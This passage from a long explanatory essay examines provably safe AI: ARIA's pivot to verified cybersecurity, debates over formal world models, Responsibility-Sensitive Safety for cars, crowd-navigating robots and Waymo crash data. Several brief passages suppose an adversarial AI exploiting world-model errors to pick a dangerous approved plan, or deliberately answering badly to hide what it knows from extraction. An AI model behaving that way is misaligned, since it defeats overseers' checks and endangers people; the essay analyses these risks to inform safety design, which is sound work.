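The second phase of applications never happened. The changes began in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, for which it had offered a single £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He also wanted results sooner, and thought information technology offered much faster feedback than other fields. His first choice for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

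ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications too, and shifted its focus from physical systems to cybersecurity. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the 2026 version of the programme's thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient.

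These reasons don't include a failed attempt to model power grids or supply chains. But the cancelled phase would have tested whether the teams' models were good enough to control a real system, so the change of course isn't evidence that modelling works in those domains either.

### Cybersecurity first

Cybersecurity meets the 2024 criteria very well, especially under ARIA's definition. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals defines "pure cyber" as operations carried out by "sending bits through wires". ARIA argues that this attack surface is bounded and that defenders could, in principle, describe it completely. If they prove that a program always behaves as intended, an attacker has nothing to exploit.

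The definition of "pure cyber" excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. So even in the domain that suits formal methods best, most of the damage comes from attacks outside the model, many of which rely on deceiving people.

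ARIA's call offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software, plus an independent team to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. ARIA opened another round on 4 September 2026, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. It had not yet named the winners of the earlier round.

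After cybersecurity, Ammann wants to move on to distributed software, hardware and eventually cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. Her examples include energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. Some of these systems would only recommend actions, with a guarantee relative to a formal model. Others would act on their own, with a monitor to detect problems and a backup controller to take over.

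### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann sets a different goal for epidemiology, climate, ecology and macroeconomics. She wants scientific models that are more formal, easier to audit and more useful for important decisions, "not certified autonomy". The evidence in these fields comes from many kinds of source, and scientists are often unsure what causes what. She therefore suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness.

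Suppose one part of an epidemic model for a city of a million people uses test results to put new infections at 10,000 a week. Another part, based on earlier outbreaks, assumes that 2 per cent of infected people go to hospital. Together they imply 200 admissions a week, but the hospitals report 600. A program can prove that these three claims contradict each other, which is useful for the modellers to know.

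They could fix the contradiction in at least two ways. Perhaps testing misses two infections out of three, so there are really 30,000 a week and 2 per cent lead to admission. Or perhaps the disease has become more severe, so 6 per cent of the 10,000 weekly infections lead to admission. Both models are consistent and give 600 admissions a week. But if everyone in the city eventually caught the disease once, the first model would predict 20,000 admissions in total and the second 60,000.

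Suppose an AI recommends reopening the schools. A proof of correctness would have to show that the hospitals can cope in the real epidemic. The city could require the plan to be safe in both models, just as the engineer with the tank used the worst failure rate in her range. But this works only if one of them is close enough to the truth. If people can catch the disease twice, even 60,000 admissions may be too low, and checking the original three numbers for consistency would not reveal this problem.

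## Can a proof about a model hold in the physical world?

A guarantee about a physical machine depends on the model of that machine being accurate enough. Researchers disagree about how often anyone can show that it is.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the most optimistic case in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that advanced AI would soon make it feasible to build systems that provably meet human requirements, and that no other path guarantees control over artificial general intelligence. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark explained that he meant proof in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

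Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 with a list of limitations that he expected to rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann answered him and several other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

### Proofs about software and proofs about missions

Dickson's basic objection is that mathematicians prove theorems about symbols, not about physical objects such as drones. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, and a short circuit could still have ruined it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure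 rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

He concludes that we may get guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves, over short periods, but nothing stronger. He also points out that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. Her answer is over-approximation. A rough model can support a strict guarantee if all its errors are on the safe side, as with the limit on the tank's inflow.

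It is hard to show that a model's errors are on the safe side. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was soft rubber hitting the ball, which the researchers modeled by adding three imaginary springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber, so the simulation is a useful approximation but not an over-approximation. This hardly matters in table tennis, because a mistake only loses a point.

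Dickson also accuses the proposals' advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out in reply that the 2024 proposal lets a specification include probabilities of harm. Ammann likewise calls the choice between complete certainty and a mere estimate a false one. A proof that some component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees is still a guarantee. This is a fair defence of the 2024 proposal, though Tegmark did ask for harm to be impossible. The defence also does not explain where the 1 per cent comes from. Dickson observes that engineers usually get failure rates from past results, which may not cover a new machine or a new kind of attacker.

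Ammann accepts that it is an open question how far ahead anyone can verify, but argues that even brief guarantees are useful if a safe fallback is ready when they expire.

Another objection is that a proof about a design may not hold for a particular machine. If a company publishes a proof about its DNA synthesiser, a customer can check the proof, but she can't see whether the device on her bench is wired as the proof assumes. Dickson expects that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to one system, along with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. Cryptography can show that a certificate belongs to a certain design or a certain chip's secret key, but not that the factory followed the design, so some of the inspections Dickson describes would still be necessary.

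### Are the rules known?

A proof about a physical system requires rules for how the system behaves. Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll and argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. He expects these theories to hold at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar claim, and add that the specification can forbid the AI from moving the system into conditions where the theories might fail.

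Omohundro could be right about the laws of physics and Dickson could still be right about what we can prove, because knowing the laws may not let us work out their consequences. For example, a biologist can accept the Standard Model and have no way to calculate from it whether a new drug will damage the liver.

A *sound abstraction*, which omits detail but no possible behaviour, is meant to connect the laws to a usable model. The tank's full physical state includes the position and speed of about 3 × 10²⁷ water molecules, while the model contains only the level. Let f be the laws of physics, which turn one full state s into the next. Let L(s) be the level in that state, and let g(x) be the set of levels the model permits after a level of x. Ignoring probabilities, the abstraction is sound if, for every full state s,

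L(f(s)) ∈ g(L(s))

For any arrangement of molecules that corresponds to a level of x, the level that physics produces a minute later must be one the model permits.

Under the model's rule for "shut", the level afterwards lies between 0 and x. This rule is false because water expands as it warms. If the valve shuts with 97 litres in the tank at 20 degrees and the water then warms to 60 degrees, it will take up about 98.5 litres, which breaks the 98-litre limit even though the valve and the gauge both worked perfectly. Trying to derive the rule from physics would have exposed this mistake, without any need to simulate the molecules. No water comes in, so the number of molecules can't go up, but the water's volume also depends on its temperature. The engineer would then have to add temperature to the model or shut the valve earlier.

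The tank example relied mostly on conservation of matter, but many important questions have no such shortcut. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sound abstraction from basic physics as "very ambitious" and name the immense amount of computation it needs as one of the main challenges. They suggest building it in layers, the way physicists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. To show how far biology is from this, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of one very simple cell with two billion atoms, which covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

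The layers also probably don't fit together as neatly as this suggests. Engineers make different simplifying assumptions for optical fibres, friction and flowing water, and they usually choose those assumptions based on measurements. A physicist who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on water would struggle to predict the various kinds of ice that form under high pressure. In practice, engineers have a large collection of separate models, each with its own experimental support. That support can be very good evidence, but level 4 of the 2024 scale requires a formal derivation from physics.

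Omohundro's more practical reply is that every engineering discipline already has precise models of its own domain. Chipmakers, for example, follow design rules that make their circuits behave predictably. He and Tegmark want engineers to design new systems that can be verified, as the HACMS researchers did with their quadcopter. They don't propose to verify arbitrary existing systems. On this view, it is not a serious problem that most physical objects are too complicated to model, because engineers can avoid building such objects.

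Omohundro gives the example of bridges. Engineers have built millions of them by following written rules, and they rarely collapse. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows every rule. But the rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stay up. An AI that wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys all the rules and still collapses. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules would fail against such an adversary. Somebody could, he suggests, alter how a steel beam is made so that it lacks the strength the rules are based on. He wants future models to include attacks of this kind.

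The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024 shows how hard it can be to choose a model's level of detail. A container ship lost power, drifted out of its channel and hit one of the piers, and six people died. Omohundro asked whether provable engineering could have prevented this. A sceptic replied that modelling the ship's electrics from basic physics is hopeless, while a proof based on a circuit diagram is trivial because the diagram leaves out the possibility that the power supply fails. Omohundro answered that we generally can't prevent physical failures, but can accurately bound their probability and limit the damage. That aim is much more plausible than making harm physically impossible, and most safety engineers would share it.

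### Measuring the starting state

Even someone with perfect rules and an unlimited computer would need to know the current state of the world. Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough data. In 2024, after years of work, researchers at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

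Dalrymple and colleagues grant part of this when they admit that physics alone can't settle whether a molecule is toxic. Penicillin, for instance, obeys the same physical laws in everyone, but it is harmless to most people and can kill someone who is allergic, because the patient's immune system was already in a different state. The researchers propose inferring such facts from data and allowing conservatively for whatever remains uncertain. This works fairly well for penicillin, because doctors have decades of records and can ask patients about past reactions. A molecule nobody has ever taken has no such records, so a sufficiently conservative rule would forbid it.

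Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if its predictions have to be exact. To show that a quantity stays below a limit, we only need to know that it starts within a certain range. The proof in the earlier battery example worked for any starting temperature up to 20 degrees above room temperature. This is a good answer for systems where small differences fade or stay small, but not for systems where they grow.

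Suppose a building site has to stop its crane if the wind exceeds 15 metres per second. The forecast is a steady 8 metres per second all month. Today's measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second, and errors double every two days, as in the earlier temperature forecast. After t days, the error may be as large as

E(t) = 0.1 × 2^(t/2)

To prove that the crane is safe to use, the site manager needs 8 + E(t) to stay below 15, so E(t) must be less than 7. It stays below 7 for about 12 days. If she buys instruments ten times as accurate, the 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the proof lasts for about 19 days. The gain is 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 days, however accurate her instruments were to begin with.

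Replacing the single forecast with a range of possible winds does not help, because the range widens just as fast. It stops widening only once it includes every wind the site gets, from dead calm to a severe storm. The model is then sound, but the crane can never lift anything. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to chaos by saying the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. A guarantee weakened in this way remains true but may no longer rule anything out.

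Like the grid operator, the manager can make corrections, lowering the load when a gauge on the crane shows the wind picking up. But some harmful actions, such as releasing a virus, can't be undone once they begin. Ammann herself says that guaranteed safe AI is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the automated software-testing tool Hypothesis, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper but declined to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the world-model approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". In his view, developers no longer have to show that the AI is safe, but they have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the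 time asking directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't occur.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if doing so makes it easier to solve. An engineer can test the claim that a pipe delivers at most 3 litres a minute with a bucket and a stopwatch. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a neural network with billions of parameters will behave well, and Hatfield-Dodds himself calls such networks "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, and says the approach doesn't try to prove anything about the inside of the AI. Work on the model of the tank also lasts longer, because the tank stays the same when the water company replaces its AI with a newer one.

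However, a powerful AI may be very good at finding where the model is wrong. Suppose the verifier approves 1,000 plans, and one of them is dangerous because of an error in the model. A person who picks an approved plan at random has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. An AI that is trying to cause a disaster, and understands the plant better than the people who modelled it, will pick the dangerous plan every time. The (1 − ε)ⁿ correction for model error is therefore valid only if ε is an upper bound on the error for the steps the AI chooses. An error rate that engineers measured during ordinary operation might be far too low.

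Ammann proposes reducing this risk by requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information, leaving very little room to hide anything harmful. But few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer. An operator can usually balance a power grid in many ways, for example. She could ask for the cheapest safe plan, but proving that no cheaper one exists is often much harder than proving that a given plan is safe. Ammann allows a weaker version, which would limit how much information the AI's choice can carry.

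Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, any of which could be false. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nothing else could ensure it either. This seems right about guarantees, but many useful safety measures don't provide one. Smoke alarms, for example, save lives without a model of how fires start. If a domain can't support a guarantee, developers still have to decide whether to spend their effort on a model or on testing, monitoring and restricting access.

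Ammann adds that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can inspect and challenge them. This is an advantage over an AI whose training data contains the assumptions implicitly, but it only applies to assumptions that somebody thought to write down. The engineer who modelled the tank never wrote "the water does not get warmer", because she didn't realise she was assuming it.

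In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates argue for the method's feasibility using closed, well-understood domains, but argue for its importance by citing the urgent need for rigorous guarantees on powerful AI. He acknowledges that different people often make these two arguments, but the gap matters for anyone deciding how much to rely on the method. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications would add up. Verified software, power grids and water systems would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a human attacker could do. That is a good reason to build them, but they would not by themselves provide a guarantee about a general-purpose AI that talks to people and carries out research.

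### Could the AI supply the model?

Advocates often hope that AI will close the gap between today's models and the ones they need. Dickson agrees that AI helps find proofs, but thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. He argues that an AI that could model human biology would be so advanced that its help would come too late. Ammann expects useful help much sooner, from AI assistants that suggest parts of a model or generate surprising consequences for human experts to check.

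The strongest results since then have been in software. In a 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presented AI systems that write programs with proofs of correctness. The systems succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and on 27 per cent in Lean. His group was also building a verified messaging app. Like the AI-written proofs about compilers, these results show that AI can do much of the proving, but they don't show whether it can model a hospital.

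Dalrymple and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't depend on recent results. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do without predicting their effects. So if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a plan can succeed without an accurate prediction, because whoever carries it out can adjust along the way. Second, causing harm usually takes less knowledge than ruling it out. For example, a poisoner can use a well-known poison, while a regulator certifying a new chemical has to consider every way it might affect the body.

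A theorem from 2025 gives the argument more support than one might expect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent capable enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings, and that other people can extract the model by watching what the agent chooses. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.
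- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. On each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

Suppose we want to extract from an agent the probability that a sticky valve shuts when the agent tells it to. We give the agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 attempts: the valve shuts at most k times, or it shuts more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the valve shuts 90 per cent of the time, a capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 or 80, and will switch to "at most k" when k reaches about 90. We can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent or asking it what it believes.

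If p is the true probability of some change of state, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of an event with a true probability of one half will be within about 7.5 percentage points. Rare events are harder to estimate, and safety specifications are mostly about rare events. If the tank's valve sticks once in 10,000 closings, the error could be as large as 0.0015, which is 15 times the true probability. The extracted model might then put the failure rate anywhere between zero and about one in 630. To guarantee an estimate within half of the true value, the agent would have to handle goals of about 89,000 steps. The formula gives the worst case and the actual error may be much smaller, but Richens and colleagues confirm that an imperfect agent need not learn about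 rare events at all.

The researchers tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that the method can't work on an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, since it can perform perfectly without having learned the probabilities.

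So Dalrymple and colleagues seem to be right that broad, long-term competence requires a model, but it is less clear that people could audit it. The extraction procedure produces a table of probabilities. For 20 states and five actions, the table has 2,000 entries, which a patient person could read. But a plant with 100 components, each either working or broken, has about 10³⁰ states. Someone also has to list the states before extraction begins. If the list omits the water's temperature, so will the table, even if the agent has learned that warm water expands.

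The theorem also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goals it receives. An AI that wanted to hide something could deliberately choose badly on the questions that mattered, and the table would then be wrong in those places. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists, and they leave scalable ways of extracting it to future work. For now, the theorem is better evidence that accurate models are possible than that we could get one we understand.

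### A bet on a lock

Most of these arguments are hard to settle, but one has become a public bet. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could show the approach working, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that the project wouldn't succeed. Ben Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

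Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that the lock can't be mechanically picked, and has made at least three matching copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. The people trying to pick the lock will see the full design in advance, so its security can't depend on secrecy. If the locks are made in time, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and all fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if any attempt succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were ever made, each man gives half his stake to charity. The team that runs the forum LessWrong will settle any dispute.

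A lock should be a favourable case because it is small, people design every part of it, and it has one job. But the proof would have to cover real metal, including worn pins and small differences between copies, and someone would have to define picking. During the negotiations, people asked about a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket, and about an electronic key that senses the inside of the lock and changes shape to fit. A definition that excludes too much would make the proof easy but leave the lock insecure.

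Goldhaber later put the chance of success below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. If the deadline at the end of December 2026 passes because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, though it will give some indication of how many people think it is worth attempting.

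## Can unpredictable people be included in a world model?

A car or a delivery robot has to move among people, so proving that it is safe requires a model of what those people may do next. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They point out that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

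Their remedy is nondeterminism, which the tank example used for its inflow. For a pedestrian, the set of behaviours the proof must cover can be simple enough for anyone to read, such as "walks in any direction at up to 2 metres per second". The ACAS X proof similarly assumed only that pilots respond within certain limits. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a single system can mix levels of rigour, with a very exact model of a car's sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

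### How far behind should a car drive?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, applied this idea to traffic. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and they called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another car along a single lane. The rear car has to keep a gap large enough to avoid a collision in the worst case the model allows:

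- The front driver brakes suddenly, as hard as the model permits.
- The rear car takes a moment to respond, and accelerates during that moment.
- The rear car then brakes only as hard as it can be sure of braking.

The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes by at least b, and the front car by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

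Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes. By then it is moving at 21.5 metres per second, so it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 43 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that British learner drivers are taught to leave.

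The proof resembles the one for the tank. While the gap is larger than d, the rear car can drive in any way. If the gap shrinks to d, the rear car has to respond as described above, and d is just large enough for that response to work. The same reasoning applies again once the gap has reopened, or once the rear car has stopped and can safely set off. The proof holds for any pattern of braking, coasting or speeding up by the front driver within the limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, contains a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS.

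In heavier traffic, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This takes little computation, but it depends on the rules Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose. If drivers also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. The computer would then have to consider all the cars together, and the proof would need a different method.

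B is the weak point because the rear car can't measure how good the front car's brakes are. A larger B covers more of what the front driver might do, but it requires a longer gap. The table keeps the other numbers the same and assumes every car is 5 metres long and leaves exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
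| 4 m/s² | 18 m | 3,100 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| No limit (the car may stop instantly) | 68 m | 980 |

Assuming the front car could stop instantly, rather than brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, cuts road capacity by about a third. But if the rear car leaves a gap of 43 metres and the front driver brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the proof no longer applies, and in the worst case the cars collide at about 6 metres per second.

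Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last row of the table because it requires treating every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other. Engineers can measure brakes, but choosing the values also requires deciding how much congestion to accept in order to protect against an unusually hard stop.

### When no movement is safe

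A 68-metre gap is inconvenient but still lets cars move, whereas a model that allows a wider set of behaviours doesn't. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the pavement, one metre from a car's path, and the model lets her walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. She can be in front of the car in half a second, which is also the car's response time, so the car won't have begun to brake. A collision is therefore possible at any speed above zero, and most city streets have people standing about a metre from the traffic.

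Other drivers cause the same difficulty. A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot guarantee its safety if the drivers around it may swerve into it at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the only way to avoid ever being in that position is "staying in the parking lot", and a guarantee that requires the car never to drive is vacuous.

Robots that move through crowds face a version of this problem, which *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls the freezing robot problem. A typical planner predicts where each person might be over the next few seconds, and its predictions become less certain further into the future. In a dense crowd, these possible positions soon cover the whole floor. The planner then finds no safe way forward, so the robot stops or makes a large detour, even though a person could have walked through.

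Trautman showed that better predictions don't solve this. Suppose three people walking side by side take up 1.5 metres of a corridor 2 metres wide. A robot 60 centimetres wide is coming the other way, with a perfect forecast of where each of them would walk if it weren't there. The forecast gap is 10 centimetres too narrow for the robot, so it stops, even though one of the three would probably turn her shoulders to let it past. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make way swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall.

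Trautman's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, with each path bending to make room for the others. He tested it in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, in a study of 488 runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. An advanced planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

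So the robot needs to model how people respond to it as well as how they move. Trautman's model gives probabilities, but knowing that people usually step aside is not enough for a worst-case proof. The proof would need a guaranteed minimum response, for example that everybody moves at least 10 centimetres when a robot approaches at walking pace. But someone looking at a phone, or who can't see the robot, may not move at all.

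### Why roads are easier than crowds

On a dry road, ordinary tyres can slow a car at no more than about 10 metres per second squared. The modeller can use this limit whatever the driver is thinking, and a radar can measure the car's speed and distance.

Traffic law further narrows the set of behaviours a car must plan for. If a car on the main road had to assume that any driver waiting in a side road might pull out, it would have to slow almost to a halt at the junction. RSS lets it assume that those drivers will normally give way. But another RSS rule requires the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing a different one, so it can't insist on its right of way.

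Even the braking limit is partly a convention. A car that hits a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it, so a pile-up can break the assumption behind the 43-metre gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring drivers to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and argues that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. A robot crossing a dining hall can also use physical limits, but the people walking there have no equivalent of the highway code.

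RSS also has a modest specification, which requires that the car never cause an accident but allows it to be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if everybody followed the rules, but not everybody does. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a person driving a Tesla caused a pile-up of at least five vehicles, including an empty driverless Waymo taxi. A man and his dog died. A car in the taxi's position could have satisfied RSS. Society can accept such a specification for cars because courts and insurers already divide the blame for accidents in much the same way.

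It is hard to think of anything in a conversation that limits a person's behavior the way a braking limit constrains a car. A man getting advice from a chatbot about his savings can change his mind after a single sentence, and no instrument measures how close he is to doing so. He might do almost anything next, so a chatbot that had to be safe for every possibility could not say anything.

There are sometimes limits on what can happen after the conversation. If the man's bank caps transfers at £500 a day, he can't send more than that in a day, whatever the chatbot tells him. The proof is trivial and requires no model of his mind. But the proof covers only transfers from that account, and nobody can put a similar cap on what he comes to believe or whom he stops trusting.

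### Predicting choices instead of limiting them

A modeller could instead try to learn from data what people are likely to do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented a model intended as a step towards predicting human behaviour in every domain. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of some participants in the test data well, and did very well on the "cognitive decathlon", a set of prediction tests that its creators devised. They regard the model as a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind.

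*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this. It describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur provides no mechanism to explain how people reach decisions. It also argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including patterns no human would produce.

The second criticism matters for safety, though the lack of a mechanism might not, since a car doesn't need a theory of the mind. The proof relies on the limit on B to exclude some behaviour altogether. A model flexible enough to learn any pattern excludes nothing in advance, so it can give a near-certain probability that a driver will give way, but no guarantee.

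Suppose we turn a learned predictor into a set by drawing a region around each driver that contains their actual next move 99.9 per cent of the time. A taxi that meets 1,000 drivers a day will, on average, meet one who moves outside their region. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula gives a guarantee of only 37 per cent for the whole day. Most of those surprises would be harmless, but the proof can't show which ones.

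Predictions of people's behavior can also become wrong when the machine they are reacting to changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about driving simulators, which need a model of human drivers. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts a car's accident rate to within one in a billion. They then install new driving software that, once in 100 million times, makes an odd move that confuses the people nearby and causes a crash. Nobody has seen drivers react to that move, so the simulator probably doesn't include their reaction. It would then miss an accident rate ten times its supposed margin of error, even though it was accurate for the old software. Centaur would have to generalize further, from psychology experiments to streets where people are reacting to a machine.

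*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws a related distinction between prediction and assurance. A model may learn from past data that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To assure safety, engineers need to know what would happen to a particular car if visibility fell, or if its sensors became less reliable at the same time, and a correlation doesn't establish these causal effects.

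Zou regards the two as complementary, and a car can use both. Suppose it needs to merge into a busy lane. A learned predictor can pick out a driver who looks likely to let it in, and the car can begin to move over. A rule like the one for following distance keeps enough room for the car to abandon the attempt if the driver doesn't let it in. A wrong prediction then causes a delay of a few seconds instead of a collision. But the safety still comes from the set, so the method works only where somebody can write down a set that isn't too wide.

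### Safety records without a proof

Driverless taxis already carry passengers among unpredictable people, and the best evidence that they are safe is statistical. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent rarer. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

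These are the company's own figures, but it calculates them from public crash reports, and other researchers can repeat the analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, uses reports from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, and counts only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Their crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish how far their driverless cars travel.

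*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the same study found Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. A car can control its distance from the vehicle ahead, but not how closely the driver behind follows it. In Los Angeles County, reported crashes involving Waymo's cars rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, which is consistent with this limit on what a car can control.

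This record is more useful than a proof about following distance for deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in these cities. The proof covers one manoeuvre and assumes the car measures every gap and speed correctly. The crash figures reflect whatever went wrong, including bad sensors, software errors and strange behaviour by other people, and nobody had to list these possibilities beforehand.

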